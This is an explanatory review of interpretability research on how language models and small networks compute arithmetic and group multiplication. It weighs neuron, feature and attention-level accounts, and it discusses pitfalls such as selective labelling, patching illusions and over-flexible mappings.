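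At this point, the model computes an ordinary sum rather than counting around a 12-month circle. When Feucht and colleagues patched the state for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, because August is the eighth month and 8 + 6 = 14. Even on month questions that the model got wrong, 63% of these patches produced the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed at the later step of converting the sum to a month, such as 14 to February.

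To find the responsible neurons, they measured how much of each neuron's output direction $d$ lies in the 16-dimensional subspace that carries the sum:

$$\omega(d) = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. A random direction would score about 0.06, and 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. Setting these 28 to zero lowered addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%. The rest of the model stayed intact in both experiments, so the 28 neurons account for most of this block's contribution, not for the whole calculation.

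Each neuron's activation repeats as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each neuron writes to the circle with the same period. On "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons point in various directions on their circle but add up to a vector at the angle for 22. On the month, weekday and hour questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through their gate and the other through the second factor of the product. A gated MLP can therefore carry out the multiplication in the formula above. On plain addition, however, both factors respond to both numbers.

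### The matching transcoder features

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the selection with transcoder features in the same layer. They kept every feature with $\omega$ above 0.4 for the same subspace, which gave 50, 48 and 87 features in three transcoders. Most were close copies of the 28 neurons.

In the transcoder with 87 features, 63 had an output direction with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to one of the neurons. Over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, the activations of these 63 features had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their matching neurons. The other 24 matched less well, and only 10 of them were active on any addition prompts.

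The selection rule makes some similarity inevitable. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 in 16 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in the full stream of 4,096. The fair baseline is therefore other directions that pass the same rule. The correlation of 0.78 is better evidence, because the rule selects features only by what they write, not by when they fire.

Ablation gave the following accuracies on addition.

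| What the researchers removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

The paper's main text presents 30.6% as the accuracy after removing the neuron features, but its appendix gives that figure for removing all 87. If the effects were additive, removing all 87 would leave accuracy near 75%, because removing the 24 weaker matches alone has no effect. The joint-ablation interaction is therefore 63.7 − 19.1 − 0 = 44.6 points.

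This may be because accuracy changes only when the right answer is no longer the model's top prediction. A small drop in the right answer's lead can leave accuracy unchanged on its own but lower it after a larger drop. Either way, the 24 features seem to contribute something, so it is hard to dismiss them as artefacts of incomplete training, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do. Repeating the test with logit differences would show how much they contribute.

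These results support the claim that the transcoders represent the same step as the neurons. They add little evidence that layer 18 performs the addition, because Shabalin and Piotrowski searched only that layer.

### One sum under both descriptions

In an invented example of the heuristic account, three groups of neurons are active for 18 + 4. One promotes numbers from 15 to 25, another promotes even numbers, and the third promotes numbers ending in 2. Each group adds one point to every number it promotes, and the model outputs the number with the most points, which is 22.

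In the periodic account, the model adds angles. On the period-10 circle each step is 36°, so 18 is at 288° and 4 is at 144°. Their sum is 432°, the same as 72°, which corresponds to a last digit of 2. On the period-5 circle, 216° + 288° = 504°, or 144°, which is a remainder of 2. On the period-100 circle, 64.8° + 14.4° = 79.2°, the angle for 22. If every circle counts equally, a candidate answer $y$ gets the score

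$$\sum_T \cos\frac{2\pi(y-22)}{T}$$

The table uses the six periods that Feucht and colleagues found.

| Candidate | Points from three rules | Score from six waves |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 3.12 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.27 |
| 21 | 1 | 3.06 |
| **22** | **3** | **6.00** |
| 23 | 1 | 3.06 |
| 32 | 2 | 3.12 |
| 122 | 2 | 6.00 |

Both methods choose 22 over its neighbours, and in both, each group of units rules out some of the wrong answers. They differ on 122 because all six periods divide 100. The waves therefore have the same values at 22 and 122, and the model needs some other signal to separate them, such as the linear part of the helix. Feucht and colleagues saw the same confusion between numbers 100 apart when they patched month questions into addition prompts. The patch for "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14. A rule for a range of small sums would not predict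 the increase for 114.

### Whether the two accounts compete

For remainders, the two accounts can describe the same neuron. The function $(1+\cos \pi n)/2$ is 1 when $n$ is even and 0 when it is odd, so a rule for even sums is a wave with period 2. Feucht and colleagues found one neuron in layer 18 that fires for odd sums and another that fires when both numbers are even. Ablating the pair moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Nikankin and colleagues would presumably class both as remainder heuristics, and their account predicts the same errors, so this experiment doesn't favour either account.

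Some neurons that seem to detect a range of sums may also follow a wave. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 22 stays above 80% of its maximum from 12 to 32, so on sums below 100, a neuron that follows it would look like a detector for that range. But no function of the sum alone can describe a neuron that detects equal operands, because 11 + 11 fits that rule and 18 + 4 doesn't, though both make 22.

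The studies also cover different parts of the calculation.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Location of the sum | MLP blocks from layer 16 on | Built in MLP blocks 14 to 18 | MLP block 18 |
| Units | About 200 neurons per layer | Heads, MLP blocks and some neurons | 28 neurons |
| Role of the units | Detect a pattern and promote fitting numbers | Move, combine or read helices | Write the sum to one circle each |
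| Algorithm | Many separate rules | Addition of angles | Addition of angles in base 10 |

They agree well on location, just past the middle of each model and at the last position. Their differences might be reconciled if periodic neurons compute the sum in the middle layers and later neurons use it to promote particular numbers as outputs. The range neuron in layer 24 fits this explanation. Two neurons that Arora and colleagues found in instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B also fit it, one in layer 21 for the last digit of the sum and one in layer 28 for the tens digit. Earlier researchers had found the same kinds of feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoders that span several layers. But Arora and colleagues searched for neurons whose scores predicted these digits, so their results show that such neurons exist, not that they are typical of late layers.

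Researchers agree less on how many neurons take part. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B belong to a circuit for a particular digit position, compared with 1.5% for Nikankin and colleagues and 0.2% for Feucht and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies select neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* ranks neurons by how well they distinguish digits, and a neuron can do this without much affecting the answer.

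The accounts conflict on whether the neurons work separately. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features that earlier researchers found as only part of a more complex mechanism, in which unrelated rules each contribute a little to the answer. In the account by Feucht and colleagues, a neuron's output may point away from the answer, and only the sum over its cluster points toward it. The 2026 study comes closest to joining the two views because it finds periodic functions in individual neurons, but it doesn't classify those neurons by heuristic or test the accounts against each other.

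Such a test could first count how many of the 28 neurons are also among the 200 that Nikankin and colleagues would select in layer 18. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 0.4 neurons by chance, so even a few shared neurons would be informative. The two teams used different versions of Llama, so a researcher would have to make both selections in one of them. A sharper test would check whether a range neuron that fires for sums from 12 to 32 also fires for sums from 112 to 132. If it does, it follows a wave; otherwise, the range is the better description.

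## How agreement can mislead about the mechanism

Descriptions of a network can agree because arithmetic guarantees it, because the same units matter for every task, or because several different circuits pass the same test. Even when researchers have ruled out all three explanations, agreement can still lead them to the wrong mechanism. In the best-documented case, two teams reached different conclusions about networks small enough for researchers to examine every weight.

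### Two algorithms for multiplying permutations

The networks have one hidden layer and learn to multiply the elements of a group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. A small example is the group of six permutations of the places 1, 2 and 3, where the product $ab$ means "do $b$, then $a$". If $b$ swaps 1 and 2 and $a$ swaps 2 and 3, then $ab$ sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. The network receives $a$ and $b$ and assigns a logit to each of the six candidate answers $c$.

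In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that such networks multiply matrices. Each permutation of three places corresponds to a symmetry of an equilateral triangle that moves the corners in the same way, and each symmetry is a 2×2 matrix $\rho$. Combining two permutations then amounts to multiplying their matrices. Mathematicians call this assignment an irreducible representation, because it doesn't split into smaller ones. The network would look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them, and give candidate $c$ the logit

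$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity, whose trace is 2. Reflections of the triangle have trace 0 and rotations by a third of a turn have trace −1, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and proposed a different algorithm. Here, a coset is the set of all permutations that send one given place to another, such as 1 to 3. A neuron adds a number that depends on $a$ to a number that depends on $b$. The table gives the sums for an example neuron that tests whether $ab$ sends 1 to 3.

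| | $a$ sends 1 to 3 | $a$ sends 2 to 3 | $a$ sends 3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ sends 1 to 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| $b$ sends 1 to 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| $b$ sends 1 to 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The sum is 0 exactly when $ab$ sends 1 to 3. The neuron's nonlinear function (ReLU) turns negative sums into 0, so a second neuron with reversed signs has to cover those cases. If either neuron fires, $ab$ does not send 1 to 3, and the network favours candidates that also do not send 1 to 3. There are nine such cosets, one for each pair of places, and together they identify the answer.

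If the neurons acted as perfect on/off switches, the network would in effect count how many cosets each candidate shares with $ab$. The table compares this count with the trace for the example above.

| Candidate sends 1, 2, 3 to | Trace | Cosets shared with $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| **3, 1, 2** | **2** | **3** |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −1 | 0 |

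The two scores always differ by 1. Adding a constant to every logit does not change the model's probabilities, so nobody could use the network's output to tell these idealised algorithms apart.

### Why the evidence fitted both algorithms

Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with the 120 permutations of five places. Their main network used two representations. The standard representation is the 4×4 counterpart of the triangle matrices, and the sign representation is a single number, 1 if a permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd.

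These representations appeared at every level of the network. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 dimensions, which matches the 16 entries of the standard representation's matrix plus one for the sign representation. The matrices $\rho(ab)$ could be recovered almost exactly from the neurons. The traces for the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits. Ablating the standard representation of $ab$ raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

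A network that used cosets would give much the same results, so the convergence is weaker than it looks. For three places, the answers to the nine coset questions form a 3×3 table of ones and zeros. Subtracting 1/3 from every entry gives the triangle matrix in other coordinates. A network that computed only coset membership would therefore also contain $\rho(ab)$, and ablating the representation would remove the coset information. Chughtai and colleagues also projected the embeddings, neurons and outputs onto the same representations, so the three levels were not independent chances to discover another algorithm.

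Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks for five places and 100 for six, and found that almost all neurons took nearly constant values within the cosets of some subgroup. Their best evidence against the matrix account is that the output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, while those of neurons for different cosets of the same type averaged −0.2%, even though these neurons often used the same representation.

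They also tested the coset account with interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one that contains only zero, so a network can't use the coset algorithm. The table gives the average accuracies.

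| Intervention | Permutations of five places | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention has the same kind of effect in both groups, so passing these tests is weak evidence for cosets. Stander and colleagues had found it particularly telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account did not predict. But the loss fell in the modulo-53 networks too. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing $\text{ReLU}(x) = (x + |x|)/2$. The $x/2$ terms cancel in the sum over neurons, so switching to the absolute value roughly doubles the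 signal.

The control may be less reliable than it seems. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition use "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that behave somewhat like cosets. If so, the effects of the interventions might depend on a structure that both kinds of network share, and would still not establish the exact coset algorithm.

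### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues concluded that each team had found a real property of the neurons but not how the neurons work together. In the three-place example, the triangle matrices always move corners to corners. Along a fixed direction $p$ parallel to one side of the triangle, the corners lie at 2, 0 and −2 in suitable units. These are the numbers the example neuron adds and subtracts. Its inputs are therefore linear combinations of the matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed.

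Each ordered pair of corners has one neuron, nine in total, though several neurons can also split the computation for a pair. For the algorithm to treat all inputs alike, every neuron must use the same $p$ and have output weights that match its corners. In the example, the right answer then scores 4 (up to scale), two candidates score 1 and three score −2. This gives the same winner as the trace and the coset count, but different scores for the other candidates.

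To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A program works as follows.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
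4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 exceeds the limit in step 3.

If an explanation leaves out something important, the limit in step 3 is large and the guaranteed minimum accuracy drops towards zero. Wu and colleagues applied this method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five places. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum of 0% for all of them. Their own explanation gave 50.4% on average, with nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Computing the guarantee from their explanation took about a third of the time needed to try every input. This saving matters because trying every input also guarantees the accuracy, but without explaining how the network works.

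All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams had reported. So even complete agreement about individual neurons did not establish how they combined. In many of the unexplained networks, $p$ varied between neurons or some pairs of corners were missing.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation. They had to turn Stander and colleagues' informal account into a program, and some of the worst-case assumptions they made may have been unnecessary.

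Their account also explains why networks learned the standard representation more often than another 4×4 representation. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the two to be equally simple and could not explain the preference. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices permute has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. A difference like this is better evidence than another match between embeddings and outputs, because the matrix account did not predict it.

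*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes trained networks as using irreducible representations. That description is compatible with the unified account but leaves out how the neurons combine the representations.

### Neurons chosen for their labels

In language models, researchers can rarely check an algorithm this closely and often rely on labels. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to the summary in *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model first determined that Dallas is in Texas, then predicted "Austin" from the ideas "Texas" and "say a capital".

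Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a similar question about Dallas. They used attribution scores to identify 257 neurons, then selected 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They call the match with the Claude categories striking because both the model and the units differ.

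The match is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers knew the categories when they chose the neurons. They left out 234 of the 257 neurons (91%), and those might support a different explanation. The question also contains the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and the answer is "Austin", so almost any model would have high-scoring neurons related to these words. Only "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers also sorted some neurons generously. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas, so it could equally have gone in the "Texas" group.

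Arora and colleagues also steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other states' capitals. This supports the claim that these neurons help specify which state's capital to name, and that the model can still answer with a capital without that information.

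The best evidence comes from neuron 8,079 of layer 23, which belongs to the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues varied its activation on 50 questions about different cities. In most of them, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore helps the model move from state to capital for more than one state.

The result for the "state" group is harder to interpret. Other neurons may do the same job, the effect may be too small to change the top prediction, or the neurons may respond to the word "state" without contributing much to the answer. Measuring the change in the logits would help distinguish a small effect from none. Until then, the label "state" only describes what activates these neurons.

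The steering results also do not establish the order of the steps. A researcher could test whether "Dallas" neurons activate "Texas" neurons by ablating the first group and measuring the second. To test whether the "Texas" neurons specify the state, the researcher could replace their activations with those from a question about a Californian city and check whether the answer changes to "Sacramento". The Anthropic team made a similar replacement on a prompt asking for the opposite of "small". When they replaced the activations for "antonym" with those for "synonym", Claude answered "little" instead of "large".

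Two controls would show how much the selection contributed. Someone who doesn't know the six categories could sort all 257 descriptions. Researchers could also steer random groups from the other 234 neurons, trying the same range of factors for each. If many of these groups also changed the top prediction, the changes for the labelled groups would be less informative. Even with these controls, the two studies would show that Claude and Llama solve the problem in similar ways, but would not confirm one model's circuit at two granularities.

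### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Automatic feature labels can also look convincing when there is no learned mechanism to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, labelled the features automatically, and scored each label by how well a language model could use it to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained Pythia models.

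Even with random weights, a transformer gives each token its own embedding vector, and some of the differences between these vectors persist through the layers. An SAE can then learn a feature that is active on "Mary" and little else. A language model will accurately describe this feature as "the name Mary", but the feature reflects the input text rather than anything the network has learned.

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron and a feature that are both labelled "female names", each with a high description score of 0.80. If features from a randomised copy of the model score 0.75 on average, the high scores are little evidence of a learned mechanism, because structure already in the text could account for most of them. Even if the labels are accurate and both units respond to the same words, neither necessarily helps determine the model's answer.

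The paper's first title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The newer title makes a narrower claim, which the evidence supports better. The similar scores show that scores alone can't establish that a feature is part of a learned computation, but they don't show that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. A trained model may have more abstract features, such as one for a repeated name, whatever the name, but an average score can hide this difference.

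*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained language model but makes parts of the SAE random, then tests whether a fully trained SAE does better. This control shows how much of the result comes from learning the right features, whereas using a random language model shows how much comes from the text.

For a circuit claim, the simplest control is to repeat the entire analysis, including the selection and labelling of units, on a randomised copy of the model. The copy can't do the task, so it has no working circuit. Faithfulness scores are meaningless in the copy because they are calculated by dividing by the difference between the full model and the fully ablated one, which is close to zero. But if the procedure still returns neurons and features with matching labels, the same kind of match in the trained model is weak evidence for a circuit.

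### Interventions that open a dormant route

Interventions are a better test than labels, but an intervention can create the effect it is supposed to measure. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied patches that change an activation along only one direction $v$, a unit vector:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{base}} + v\,\big(v \cdot x_{\text{source}} - v \cdot x_{\text{base}}\big)$$

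Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the answer is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John", but no later unit uses it. The second strongly affects the answer, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The base prompt then has activation (−1, 0) and the source prompt has (1, 0). Replacing the base activation's component along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the source's gives (0, 1). This changes the answer because the second coordinate is no longer 0. The direction therefore seems to carry the name, but the model normally uses neither coordinate to choose between the names.

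This matters when comparing granularities because distributed alignment search looks for directions along which a patch changes the answer. A team that finds a variable in an attention head could search for it in an MLP block, find a direction that passes the patching test, and report that the two results agree. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP block of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, even though patching the whole block had little effect.

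In the example, patching both coordinates exposes the problem, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. A second test is to remove the part of $v$ that has no effect on later units and patch along what remains. Only the second coordinate remains here, and it is 0 on both prompts, so the patch changes nothing.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and desirable. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to the way that team trained and evaluated its directions. The objection is a good reason not to treat either test as decisive, and to investigate a direction that fails one test before discarding it. For example, patching a whole block can leave the answer unchanged because two real effects cancel,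 as with the block whose features scored +3.0 and −2.8.

The direction for grammatical number that Yao and colleagues found in head 13.7 of Pythia-1B does well on the first test. Changing the whole head has about the same effect as changing only this direction, and the rest of the head's output doesn't seem to help, so a dormant route is an unlikely explanation.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

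A search over directions is constrained because the mapping between the activation and the variable must be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any function, any network can be made to match any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights and reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions for the indirect-object task, which those models can't do.

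The earlier example of a network that adds three numbers shows how this can happen. If an activation holds the sum of the first two numbers, then with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 after the swap. But suppose the activation stores all three inputs, and the network later adds the second and third before adding the first. A flexible mapping can read the stored numbers, add the first two itself, and write back the activation for (4, 5, 3). The network then answers 12, as predicted, even though the mapping, not the network, added the first two numbers.

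If a team uses such mappings for heads, neurons and features, all three can match the proposed algorithm perfectly, so their agreement is no evidence for that algorithm. Allowing only linear mappings reduces the problem, but they would miss any variable that the network might store non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Researchers can fit the same kind of mapping to a randomised copy of the network and to a deliberately wrong algorithm. If either fits nearly as well as the claimed algorithm does in the trained network, the mapping is too flexible for the result to count as evidence. They should also test the mapping on inputs they didn't use to fit it. This test alone isn't enough, because a mapping that has itself learned to add will also work on new numbers.

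### What frozen attention weights hide

Two accurate analyses can also agree because they leave out the same part of the mechanism. When Arora and colleagues calculate RelP scores, they treat each head's attention weights as constants. A unit's score then includes its effect on what a head copies, but not on which positions the head attends to.

Suppose a name mover raises the logit difference by 3 if it attends only to "Mary" and lowers it by 3 if it attends only to "John". An earlier neuron shifts the head's attention from an even split to 90% on "Mary" and 10% on "John", and has no other effect. With the neuron active, the head contributes 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4. Without the neuron, the head contributes 0. Ablating the neuron would remove 2.4 points, but the neuron's score, computed with attention weights held fixed, is 0. A transcoder feature that describes the same neuron would also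 score 0, so the neuron circuit and the feature circuit would agree in omitting it.

Ge and colleagues' feature circuits needed a second analysis for the same reason. The RelP rules also hold constant the divisor that normalises the residual stream, so the scores leave out the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling.

A high faithfulness score may not reveal that a circuit is missing essential components. If a test ablates only MLP units, the attention heads still compute their attention patterns. A circuit of neurons and a circuit of MLP features can then both be nearly perfectly faithful even though they leave out essential heads.

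A researcher can expose the omission by running the model on the clean prompt while giving every head the attention weights it had on the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference falls sharply, where the heads attend is an important part of the mechanism. The researcher can then ablate a sample of low-scoring neurons and check whether the attention weights change.

Finding out why a head chose its target is harder. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add these to their circuit graphs. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, say that researchers still lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. Their method divides the space in which a head compares positions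 into a few interpretable parts. The head attends strongly where the features of two positions align in these parts. Adding either analysis to a neuron or feature circuit would let researchers compare it with a head circuit on both how the model selects information and what it then does with it.
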